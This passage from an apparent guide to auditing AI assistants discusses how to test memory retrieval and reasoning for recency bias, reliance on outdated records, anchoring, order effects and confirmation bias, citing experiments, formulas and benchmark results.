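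This argument supports only some rates of decay. Anderson and Schooler reanalysed an experiment from 1885 in which Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables after various delays. They fitted the curve $P=47.56\,T^{-0.126}$, where $P$ is the percentage of the effort saved and $T$ is the delay in hours. On this curve, savings fall by about a third between one day and 30 days, from 32 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the recency measure in *Generative Agents* falls by 97 per cent, from 0.89 to 0.027. Anderson and Schooler also tested an exponential on Ebbinghaus's data and found that it fitted badly, although Edogun and colleagues describe his curve as close to exponential. If the need for a supplier's old records also falls slowly, exponential decay will hide them too soon.

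Recency is also just one clue to whether a memory will be needed. *Recency and Context*, a later study in the same tradition, adds another clue, which is how similar the present situation is to those in which the memory was useful before. This supports scoring memories on both recency and relevance, but not letting recency regularly outweigh relevance.

A memory that is likely to be needed is not necessarily true. A word in yesterday's headlines is likely to appear again today, but this is no reason to believe yesterday's newspaper over last month's. The engineering guide's remark about "current truth" goes from the idea that a memory is likely to be needed to the idea that it is true.

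### Swapping dates, positions and last use

Swapping dates, as in the test on the twelve supplier notes, is easiest to score with pairs of equally relevant notes. Suppose "Forty valves passed inspection" is dated February and "Six valves failed inspection" is dated October in one version of the store, and the dates are reversed in the other. The score is how often the retriever ranks the newer note first, averaged over both versions. A retriever that always ranks the newer note first scores 100 per cent, while one that always ranks the note about failures first scores 50 per cent, because that note is newer in only half the runs.

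The auditor has to change every date that the system can use, including timestamps outside the text. A third version, in which both notes have the same date, shows how the retriever ranks them when neither is newer. For systems that score notes by how recently they were used, the auditor swaps the last-use times in the same way.

The order of the notes needs to be swapped separately from their dates, because many systems list retrieved notes in date order, with the newest last. Suppose an assistant reads two equally credible notes that conflict about a fact that can't change. Its answer follows the newer note in 80 per cent of runs when that note comes last and in 60 per cent when it comes first. Averaged over both orders, the answer follows the newer note 70 per cent of the time, 20 points above chance. It follows whichever note comes last 80 per cent of the time in one order and 40 per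 cent in the other, which averages 60 per cent, or 10 points above chance. An auditor who tested only the usual date order would have attributed all 30 points above chance to the date.

With more than two notes, the middle positions matter too. Edogun and colleagues cite earlier research in which models used information in the middle of a long context less well than information at either end. An old note in the middle may have little influence because of its position rather than its age. How reading order affects a belief as it forms is a separate question.

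Auditors can also test for a preference for recent notes when they can't change the dates in the store. They compare the average age of the notes the retriever returned with the average age of all the equally relevant notes. Suppose six equally relevant notes are 1, 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 months old, an average of 6 months. If the retriever returns the three newest, their average age is 2 months, 4 months below the overall average. A random choice would pick those three once in 20 tries on average, so the auditor needs many queries. The comparison must leave out irrelevant notes. If the firm has kept notes for ten years but has used this supplier for only one, every relevant note will be newer than the store's average, and even an unbiased retriever would seem to favour recent notes.

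An old note may be missing from the results because the system deleted it or because the retriever ranked it low. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) notes that these causes are hard to separate when testing a whole memory system, so the auditor should first check that the note is still in the store. Some systems also let the auditor turn off the preference for recent notes. *EvolveMem* (2026) has a setting for the number of days it takes a memory's recency value to halve, and leaving it empty gives every memory the same recency value. If the system still favours newer notes with the setting empty, something else is the cause, perhaps dates in the text.

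Answer accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that, in three kinds of memory, the age of a retrieved fact had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.10 at most) after controlling for the age and type of the question. These preliminary figures cover only facts that the systems had retrieved, so they can't show whether the systems failed to retrieve equally useful older facts.

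### False dates on search results

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether dates affect how language models rerank search results. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard collections. They then added an invented publication date to every passage and had the models rank the list again. The dates rose in one-year steps from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the passage in last place.

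After the dates were added, the ten highest-ranked passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the collection. One passage moved 95 places. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had the largest shifts, and larger models generally had smaller ones. For comparison, reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, and a random shuffle about 45 years newer.

That second comparison reveals a weakness in the design. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership would make its average date later. If the dates merely disrupted a model's ranking and made it swap the passages in tenth and eleventh place, the average would rise by 0.1 years. Fang and colleagues also describe a "seesaw" in which the bottom of the list became older, but random changes would cause that too, since the bottom started with the newest dates. They had no control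 in which all the passages had the same date, or in which the models ranked the list again without dates.

In their other experiment, the researchers used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Four models chose the more relevant passage in each pair. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The models reversed between 9 and 25 per cent of their choices on average.

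This is more direct evidence, but the test also needs a condition in which the chosen passage is dated 2025 and the other 1980. Suppose a model reverses 25 per cent of its choices when the other passage is newer and 15 per cent when its original choice is newer. Then only the difference of 10 points would indicate a preference for newer passages. The experiments show that irrelevant dates can change a ranking, but they don't show how much of the change comes from favouring recent dates. The seven models are also several generations old.

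### Answering from records that are out of date

A system can make the opposite mistake and use an old record that is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios in which a later remark implicitly makes an earlier one obsolete. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. Most systems had to find the two remarks in a history of unrelated conversations up to 150,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

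Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old information still holds ("Does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third mentions neither remark but depends on the current situation ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?").

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers 55.2 per cent of the time. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it passed 92 per cent of the direct questions but only 30 per cent of those that assumed the old information was still true. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg did, the figures were 69 and 14 per cent. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the gap between question types shows that a system can recognise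 that a record is out of date when asked directly, yet still accept it when a question assumes it is true.

For the direct questions, the memory system LightMem retrieved the new remark 77.5 per cent of the time, but it ranked the old remark first in 88 per cent of cases and the new one first in only 5 per cent. A retriever based on similarity would be expected to do this, because a question about cycling resembles an old note about cycling more than a new one about a broken leg. Even when LightMem had retrieved the new remark, it failed 56 per cent of the direct questions and 99 per cent of the questions with an outdated premise.

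Chao and colleagues then built a system that looks for affected records whenever new information arrives and marks them as out of date. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. It still handled only 32 to 43 per cent of the questions that never mentioned the old fact.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved, but a holiday would also explain it. Similarly, the old note about cycling may be correct again once a broken leg heals.

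Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of the old record more precisely. They numbered the statements and told the models that a higher-numbered statement replaced a lower-numbered one when the two conflicted. Each of 74 questions was tested under two conditions. In the first, the model read the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the second, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, so the model still read four statements, including the one with the right answer.

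Without the outdated statement, both models answered every question correctly. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8 per cent. In all 50 mistakes, the models gave the outdated answer, even though the statements were in chronological order, so the correct one was both newer and closer to the end.

But the outdated statements were often true in the real world. For example, the statement that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* was replaced with one crediting Thomas Kyd. A model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have been relying on its training rather than preferring an older memory. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names or reversing the chronology, so that Beaumarchais replaces Kyd and a model relying on its training would give the newer answer.

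In a related experiment, the retriever could return more text from a collection of 455 statements. Accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45 per cent with a 64-token limit to 32 per cent with a 512-token limit, although the current statement was present every time. Retrieving more notes to try to include the newest one may therefore not help.

A test can also hide this mistake if it checks only whether the current facts appear in an answer. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated conversations with ten users over a week, a month and a quarter. The longest histories averaged 1,991 sessions, and more than a third of the changes to the users' information were updates or deletions. The researchers scored answers with

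$$\text{FAMA}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA}-\lambda(1-\text{FAA})\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}}+N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA is the share of required current facts that the answer contains, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. The two $N$s are the numbers of facts to leave out and to include. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one outdated fact. If it includes all four, it scores $1-0.25=0.75$. That score is lenient if the facts include a delivery address, since adding the old address could send the parcel to the wrong place.

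Six memory systems were scored out of 300 across three kinds of task. The penalty for outdated facts lowered their scores by an average of 18.2 points after a week and 29.5 after a quarter. It also changed their ranking. On the month-long histories, MemoryOS led Nemori by 112.8 to 105.4 before the penalty, but Nemori led by 90.0 to 84.4 after it.

For language models without a memory system, the penalty fell over the same period, from 32.6 to 17.8 points. It fell because the longer histories no longer fitted in their context windows and the models missed more of the relevant facts, old and new, not because they had become better at ignoring old information. A low rate of outdated answers is reassuring only if the system could have used the outdated record.

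Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 faulty recommendations from the system that did best on that task. Sixteen relied on outdated preferences, for example by recommending a historical biography to a user who had moved on to contemporary fiction.

Overwriting old records avoids many of the failures to use the latest information. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave AI agents tasks that depended on a fact a user had revised, such as an agreed refund. Agents that retrieved old conversations by embedding succeeded in 30 to 95 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of work. Agents with a store that replaced old values succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent. In a pilot, the agent acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where the embedding retriever returned it.

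### Two sets of questions

In all four of these studies of outdated information, the system is supposed to use the newer information. A system that always took the newest record would therefore do very well, even without being able to tell when a record is out of date. To detect this, a recency audit needs one set of questions about facts that can change and another about facts that can't.

The changing-fact set could contain 100 questions about addresses, prices and contact names, each with an older and a newer record from equally good sources. The newer record is always correct. The fixed-fact set could contain 100 questions about facts such as dates of birth, each with two conflicting records. One record comes from a good source, such as a certificate, and the other from a poor source, such as a chat message. The record from the good source is newer in 50 questions and older in the other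 50.

| System | Changing facts | Fixed facts, good source newer | Fixed facts, good source older | All 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the newest record | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Always takes the oldest record | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Takes the newest record for changing facts and the good source for fixed facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

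The system that always takes the newest record gets everything right in the changing-fact set but only half right in the fixed-fact set. Its combined score of 75 per cent could be mistaken for decent performance with a few random errors, so the auditor should report the sets separately. Within the fixed-fact set, recency bias is the accuracy when the correct record is newer minus the accuracy when it is older. This gap is 100 points for the system that always takes the newest record and zero for the one that chooses at random, which is inaccurate but doesn't favour newer or older records.

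A store that overwrites old values is especially likely to fail the fixed-fact set. If the date from a chat message has replaced the one from the birth certificate, no later search can recover the right date.

Even when a fact can change, a newer value may not be authorised. Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 complete transcripts of conversations in which a customer had revised an agreed refund. It completed 75 per cent of the tasks, while the three main models in the study completed them all. Opus had found the latest amount, but in some cases declined to pay it because the only evidence for it was the customer's own claims, repeated in Opus's earlier confirmation messages. The benchmark counted these refusals as failures, though a firm might well want such caution. Questions in the changing-fact set should therefore make clear that whoever changed the fact was entitled to change it.

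Some conflicts between stored records have no single correct answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 121 cases in which a person's behaviour keeps changing back and forth, such as a sleep schedule that never settles. A rule that takes the newest record gives a definite answer every time, when it would be better to ask a question or suggest something easy to reverse. An auditor can include such cases, but should score them separately from conflicts that have one correct answer.

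Swapping the dates in the two main sets should change the answer about the supplier's address, Leeds or Hull, but not the answer about the founder's birth, where a birth certificate conflicts with a chat message. A system that ignores dates will fail to change its answer about the address, and one that always follows the newest record will wrongly change its answer about the birth.

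## Does the order of evidence, or a number seen first, change the final belief?

If the assistant has all twelve supplier notes in its context window, with no dates on them, neither the retriever nor the age of a note can make the evidence one-sided. The assistant's verdict may still depend on what it reads first.

A number that has nothing to do with the question can pull an estimate towards itself, which is anchoring in its original sense. Relevant notes can also count for more in some places in the list than in others, which is an order effect. People often call an order effect "anchoring" when early notes count for more, but the correct behaviour is different in each case. An irrelevant number should have no influence, while a relevant note, such as one about a late delivery, should have some influence, and the same amount wherever it appears in the list.

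### A number from a wheel

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. People saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, a ratio of 0.36.

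The wheel matters because its number carries no information about the answer. If a colleague guesses that 90 per cent of orders arrive on time, the assistant has some reason to raise its own estimate, since colleagues usually know something. To rule this out, the auditor can ask the assistant whether the on-time rate is above or below the last two digits of an invoice number.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, ran a version of the wheel experiment on six small language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Instead of reading one generated answer, the method computes the probability that the model gives to every answer from 0% to 100%, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the average:

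$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the rescaled probability of the answer "$i$%". The anchoring effect is $E$ after the high anchor minus $E$ after the low one. With this measure, an auditor can detect a small shift that they would miss in a single answer, but only if the developer gives them access to the model's output probabilities.

The models might have memorised the original question, so the main test used questions about other groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. Each model answered five questions with the anchors 10 and 65, then the same five with other pairs 55 points apart. In 58 of the 60 comparisons, the estimate was higher after the higher anchor. The shifts ranged from −6 to +53 points and varied a lot even within one model. With the anchors 10 and 65, for example, Phi-2's estimate shifted by 12 points for Asian countries and by 1.5 for South American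 ones.

The direction of the shifts is convincing, but not all of them look like anchoring. After a high anchor, Llama-2-7B's estimate was within six points of that anchor on every question. After a low anchor, its estimates on the main questions ranged from 18 to 78. This looks more like repeating a number from the prompt than starting from the anchor and adjusting part of the way towards the model's own opinion. On the original African question, the same model estimated 0.1 per cent after an anchor of 10 and 63 per cent after an anchor of 65, so its estimates were further apart than the anchors. The reported shifts compare only high anchors with low ones, so they don't show how far each anchor moved the estimate from what the model would have given without a number.

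In the weakest models, a small shift between anchors may reflect ignorance rather than resistance to the anchor. GPT-Neo-125M estimated that South American countries make up 48 per cent of the UN after a low anchor and 53 per cent after a high one. The true figure is about 6 per cent. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over all the answers will average about 50 whatever the question.

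Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor adds to the log-probability of each answer, and combined this with the shifts in the estimates to produce an overall sensitivity score. GPT-Neo came last with a negative score, although all ten of its main estimates rose with the anchor. The shifts are easier to interpret on their own. The log-probability measure averages over all 101 answers, so an anchor that made every percentage equally more likely would raise it without moving the estimate.

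All six models are old as well as small. Lou and Sun (2024), whose work Valencia-Clavijo reviews, examined GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They found that the models differed in their susceptibility to anchoring and that changing the prompt gave only limited protection.

### Why early or late notes might win

Anchoring predicts a primacy effect, because a reader who starts from the first note and adjusts too little for the rest will end up too close to the conclusion the first note supported. Attention that fades over the later notes would have the same result.

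Other mechanisms predict recency. Readers may forget the early notes, or bad news may seem worse when it follows good news. *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) reports that direct comparisons suggest people's beliefs are largely independent of which items they can recall, which counts against forgetting, the more obvious explanation.

Researchers can also explain both primacy and recency in language models. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, links primacy to earlier findings that models give extra attention to the first tokens of a text. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, suggests that training a model to predict the next token might make it favour nearby text, which would produce recency. Both explanations are plausible, so an auditor can't predict the direction from how the model is built.

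### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the most influential account of order effects in people in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person takes the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item:

$$S_k=S_{k-1}+w_k\,[\,s(x_k)-R\,]$$

$S_{k-1}$ and $S_k$ are the beliefs before and after item $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $s(x_k)$ is how strong the item seems, $R$ is the reference point the person compares it with, and $w_k$ is the weight of the adjustment.

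The reference point depends on the task. When people estimate a quantity, such as the share of orders that arrive on time, each item suggests a value and $R$ is the current estimate, so the estimate moves part of the way towards the new value. When they evaluate a claim, such as "the supplier is reliable", $R$ is 0 and $s(x_k)$ runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). In this evaluation mode, the weight also depends on the current belief:

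$$w_k=\begin{cases}\alpha\,S_{k-1} & \text{if the item counts against the claim}\\ \beta\,(1-S_{k-1}) & \text{if the item supports it}\end{cases}$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, from 0 to 1. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call the result a contrast or surprise effect. The higher the current belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it.

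For example, a person with full sensitivity ($\alpha=\beta=1$) might start at 0.5 and read one favourable note of strength +0.5 and one unfavourable note of strength −0.5.

| | After the first note | After the second note |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, then unfavourable | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Unfavourable, then favourable | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

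The final belief favors the side of the last note each time, which is a recency effect. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong notes on opposite sides cancel out, so the belief would return to 0.5 in both orders, but the belief of the person in the model moves past 0.5.

The model is about anchoring, but it predicts recency because the anchor is the person's current belief, not the first thing they read. Each new item replaces that anchor with an updated belief.

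A little algebra gives the size of the gap. If the favourable note has strength $a$ and the unfavourable one $-b$, the final belief when the favourable note comes last exceeds the final belief when it comes first by

$$\big[S(1-\alpha b)+\beta a\,(1-S(1-\alpha b))\big]-\big[(S+\beta a(1-S))(1-\alpha b)\big]=\alpha\beta ab$$

The gap does not depend on the starting belief $S$, and it grows with the strength of the notes. This fits the human experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), where recency was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value. If both notes are favourable, with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, they multiply the remaining doubt, $1-S$, by $1-\beta a_1$ and $1-\beta a_2$. The product is the same in either order, so order has no effect.

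All this assumes that people give their belief after each item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call the step-by-step response mode. In the end-of-sequence mode, people answer only once and make one adjustment for the evidence as a whole:

$$S_k=S_0+w_k\,[\,s(x_1,\dots,x_k)-R\,]$$

Hogarth and Einhorn expect early items to dominate here because they set the anchor. For a short series of simple items, the predictions are:

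| Evidence | Belief asked after each item | Belief asked only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Recency | Primacy |
| All on one side | No order effect | Primacy |

People tend to work through complex items one at a time even when nobody asks for a running belief, so for those items the predictions in the right-hand column change to match those in the left. In a long series, declining attention pushes the results towards primacy.

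Experiments on people have mostly confirmed the step-by-step prediction for mixed evidence. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), 40 students played the captain of a naval ship deciding whether an approaching plane was friendly. After 50 practice rounds, they learned that a plane was off the commercial routes but had identified itself as a commercial airliner. They rated it as friendlier when the identification came last, even though planes with this combination had been friendly half the time in the practice rounds.

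Wang and colleagues later gave 140 students a similar task. Before practice, the average rating out of 100 was 50.8 when the reassuring fact came last and 41.9 when it came first. By the third of four practice blocks, the gap had disappeared, perhaps because the students had become more confident and reacted less to each new fact. But *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) found order effects in three experiments with similar practice, so it is unclear how reliably practice removes them.

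### Permuting the notes

An auditor can make the same comparison with an AI system by putting the notes directly into the prompt. When the system searches for documents itself, the order of results may also change which ones it opens.

An auditor can test all 24 possible orders of four notes, but twelve notes have 479,001,600 orders, so the auditor has to test a sample. A good sample pairs each random order with its reverse, which puts every note early as often as late. Repeating some orders exactly shows how much the answer varies by chance.

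Comparing "favourable first" with "unfavourable first" reveals which end of the list wins, but can miss an effect in which both ends outweigh the middle. The auditor can instead estimate a weight for each position:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=c+\sum_{j=1}^{12}w_j z_j$$

Here $p$ is the final belief and $z_j$ is +1 if the note in position $j$ is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable. If order doesn't matter, all the weights are equal. Suppose $w_1$ is 0.9 and the others are 0.5. Swapping a favourable first note with an unfavourable later one would then lower the log odds by 0.8, enough to take the belief from 0.60 to 0.40. With six notes on each side, adding the same amount to all the weights leaves the prediction unchanged, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

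The auditor also needs to measure the system's belief without any notes. If its belief is 0.5 without notes and 0.5 with the notes in every order, the system may have weighed both sides perfectly or ignored them. Giving it only the favourable notes, and then only the unfavourable ones, shows whether the notes affect its belief at all.

If the auditor asks a language model for a probability after each note in one continuous conversation, the earlier answers stay in the context window and may act as anchors. The auditor can avoid this by copying the conversation after each note, asking the question in the copy and then discarding the copy. This method, which isn't possible with people, shows how the belief develops without letting one answer influence the next.

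The order of the questions also matters. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated the likelihoods before or after stating their initial and final beliefs. An auditor should keep the questions in a fixed order while varying the notes.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses a simulated trial in which the evidence that most favours conviction comes either first or last. Some models receive instructions to follow a particular rule for updating beliefs, and others don't. An auditor could adapt this by telling a model to follow the belief-adjustment formula, which should produce a recency effect if the test works.

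### One strong result among neutral ones

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested the effect of position alone. Models read short summaries of biological experiments and gave the probability that a hypothesis was true, for example that a particular drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cell. For the position test, each list had one summary that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine neutral ones as padding. The supporting summary appeared in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, while the padding stayed in the same order.

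They measured belief in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. An increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The position effect, measured over 768 cases, is the belief when the strong result comes first minus the average belief when it comes fourth, seventh or tenth. The right-hand column below shows the probability when the strong result comes first, if the later positions give 0.50. The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to make these forecasts.

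| Model | Effect of first position (decibans) | Belief instead of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, outputs a number directly | +1.01 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.51 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.48 |

The first four models show primacy. Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0 give slightly more weight to later positions, and GPT-5.6-sol has no detectable effect. The version of Ibis0 with the strongest primacy also made the most accurate forecasts overall, so a model can forecast accurately and still be affected by order.

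The original Qwen3 and Ibis0 each showed a position effect about half a deciban smaller when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The uncertainty interval for Qwen3's reduction only just excludes zero, so most of the evidence comes from Ibis0.

For Ibis0 without reasoning, the strong result had as much influence in last place as in first, so the effect of order could be detected only by testing the middle positions too.

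This design isolates the effect of position well, but it can't detect the contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model. A neutral item has a strength of 0, so the model predicts no change in belief when the person reads it, and therefore no order effect anywhere in this test. GPT-5.6-sol could pass and still overreact to bad news that follows good news. In a separate test, Igoe and colleagues presented supporting and opposing results together, in both orders, but they averaged the two orders because they were studying how the tested models combined the evidence.

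### Evidence that conflicts

Naphade's experiment drew on a dataset of 1,635 yes-or-no questions that people disagree about, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with paragraphs from the web on both sides. The model first answered without any documents. It then read a balanced set of supporting and opposing documents, with those that agreed with its first answer either at the start or at the end.

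Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 per cent more likely to keep its original answer when the supportive document came first, a modest primacy effect that the other three models generally shared. Repetition seems to have had a larger effect than order. In another test, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 69.8 per cent of cases after reading several rewordings of a single opposing document, compared with 62.9 per cent after reading distinct opposing documents.

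The prompt labelled the paragraphs "Document 1", "Document 2" and so on without saying that the order meant nothing, so a model could have taken the order as a ranking by relevance.

Another way to test for order effects is to compare a language model with a method that can't have them. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models points on an unknown curve one at a time and asked them to predict the rest. They gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data and estimates the uncertainty at every location. The language models' final state could change with the order of the points, while the Gaussian process's stayed the same because its calculation depends only on the set of points.

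The language models' confidence also fell and then recovered as points arrived, and it reached its lowest level sooner when the most informative points came first. This difference in timing is not evidence of bias, because models given the points in different orders had seen different points by the halfway mark. The Gaussian process also became certain sooner when the informative points came first.

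*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. GPT-4o played a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, who saw the child in turn and wrote in a shared medical record. After each of 16 visits, the software recorded how strongly the current doctor believed that an infection had caused the symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 10. The study tested all six orders of the three specialists, running each order three times.

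The paediatrician's belief rose significantly after a first round of visits to the rheumatologist, but not after a first round with the neurologist or the psychiatrist. It was also lower after two specialists if neither was the rheumatologist. Both results compare stages at which the paediatrician had heard from different people, so they show that the rheumatologist was persuasive, not that order matters. The closest result to an order effect is that the rheumatologist believed more strongly in an infection when the child had seen the neurologist before the psychiatrist than after the reverse order.

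Even there, the evidence was not the same, because a laboratory result appeared in the record only if some doctor had ordered the test, and each doctor wrote new notes after reading the old ones. A different order of visits could produce a different record. That matters to anyone who uses such a system, but it doesn't show how a model weighs a fixed set of notes. To find out, the auditor could save the notes from one run and show them to a new paediatrician in several orders.

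### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In Igoe and colleagues' position test, some models favoured the first position and others favoured the later ones, even though the task and evidence were identical.

But a single model can show opposite effects. Hämäläinen repeated a classic experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch described a person with a list of adjectives and found that people gave more weight to the ones they heard first. The new version had 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good and three bad traits, but one description listed the good traits first and the other listed the bad ones first.

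When GPT-4o had to choose which of two candidates with the same traits to interview, it showed a primacy effect, picking the one whose good traits came first in 65.5 per cent of pairs and the other in 31 per cent. When it rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, it gave both the same score in 67.5 per cent of pairs, but the rest showed a recency effect. It preferred the candidate whose bad traits came first in 23 per cent of pairs and the other in 9.5 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash had no preference when choosing, but when rating it preferred the candidate whose bad traits came first in 59 per cent of pairs and the other in only 1.5 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly refused to choose in all 200 pairs because the candidates had the same traits. Its separate ratings were mostly ties, with a small lean towards recency.

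These ratings contradict the belief-adjustment model, which predicts primacy when people read a short list of simple items and give a single answer at the end. Its predictions for people are therefore a poor guide to how a language model will behave.

Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the models' answers, whereas Igoe and colleagues found that it reduced primacy. Timing may explain the difference, since Naphade asked for the reasoning after the model had answered. Naphade also measured the average change in the probability of "yes". Even if reasoning removed an order effect, the changes in the two orders could cancel out in that average.

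The size of an order effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt, so an effect measured with one prompt may be much larger or smaller with another. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports order effects of 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points in two models with 27 billion parameters. These effects fell to 16.0 and 11.7 points in a sham condition, which was meant to separate the effect of extra context from that of organising the evidence.

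None of these experiments tests one model on the same conflicting notes in two response modes, giving a verdict after each note and giving a single verdict at the end. That comparison is central to Hogarth and Einhorn's theory, and the auditor could make it by running the supplier notes in both orders under each mode. If later notes have more influence when the assistant gives a verdict after each note, and earlier notes have more influence when it answers once, the response mode explains the direction of the order effect. If the same end of the list has more influence in both modes, the cause is more likely to be the model or the notes.

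## Does the system resist evidence against what it already believes?

An early note can gain extra influence if the assistant gives a verdict after reading it and then defends that verdict. Suppose the assistant tells the manager that the valve maker is reliable, and then a report of a late order arrives. If the assistant plays down the report because it conflicts with that answer, it shows confirmation bias in how it weighs evidence, even if its searches are fair. To detect this, an auditor has to know how much the report should have changed the answer, since it can be reasonable to keep a well-founded favourable verdict after several late orders.

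### Invented words and provable answers

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated puzzles from rules that usually hold but allow exceptions. A program can work out the correct answer after every new fact. A puzzle in this style might begin, "The Kitylu is a tool. Tools are generally made of titanium. Titanium objects are generally cubic." The correct answer to "Is the Kitylu cubic?" is yes. If the next message reports that the Kitylu is not made of titanium, the correct answer becomes no.

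The invented names prevent a model from answering from memory. The "default reasoning" puzzles contain chains of rules like the one above, mixed with irrelevant facts and disagreements between a more reliable expert and a less reliable one. In the "inheritance" puzzles, properties pass down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them. The program finds the correct answer, which is "yes", "no" or "unknown", by following the paths from the object to the property and letting specific information override general rules. Sadhu and colleagues used 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions to test nine models, including Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning.

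The model answers again after each new fact. The bias test uses the occasions when its last answer was "yes". An agreeing update then supports the claim, and a defeating update undermines it. The model's own last answer matters here, whether or not it was correct, because confirmation bias is a reluctance to leave one's own position. If $A_+$ is the model's accuracy after agreeing updates and $A_-$ its accuracy after defeating ones, the two measures of bias are

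$$\text{gap}=A_+-A_-\qquad\qquad \text{odds ratio}=\frac{\text{right}_+\times\text{wrong}_-}{\text{wrong}_+\times\text{right}_-}$$

A model that handled agreeing and defeating updates equally well would have a gap of 0 and an odds ratio of 1. On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0 per cent of agreeing updates and 3.5 per cent of defeating ones, a gap of 0.935. In 1,000 updates of each kind, that is 970 right and 30 wrong answers after agreeing updates, and 35 right and 965 wrong after defeating ones. The odds ratio is therefore (970 × 965)/(30 × 35), or about 891.

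| Model, default reasoning | Right after agreeing updates | Right after defeating updates | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 891 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 13 |
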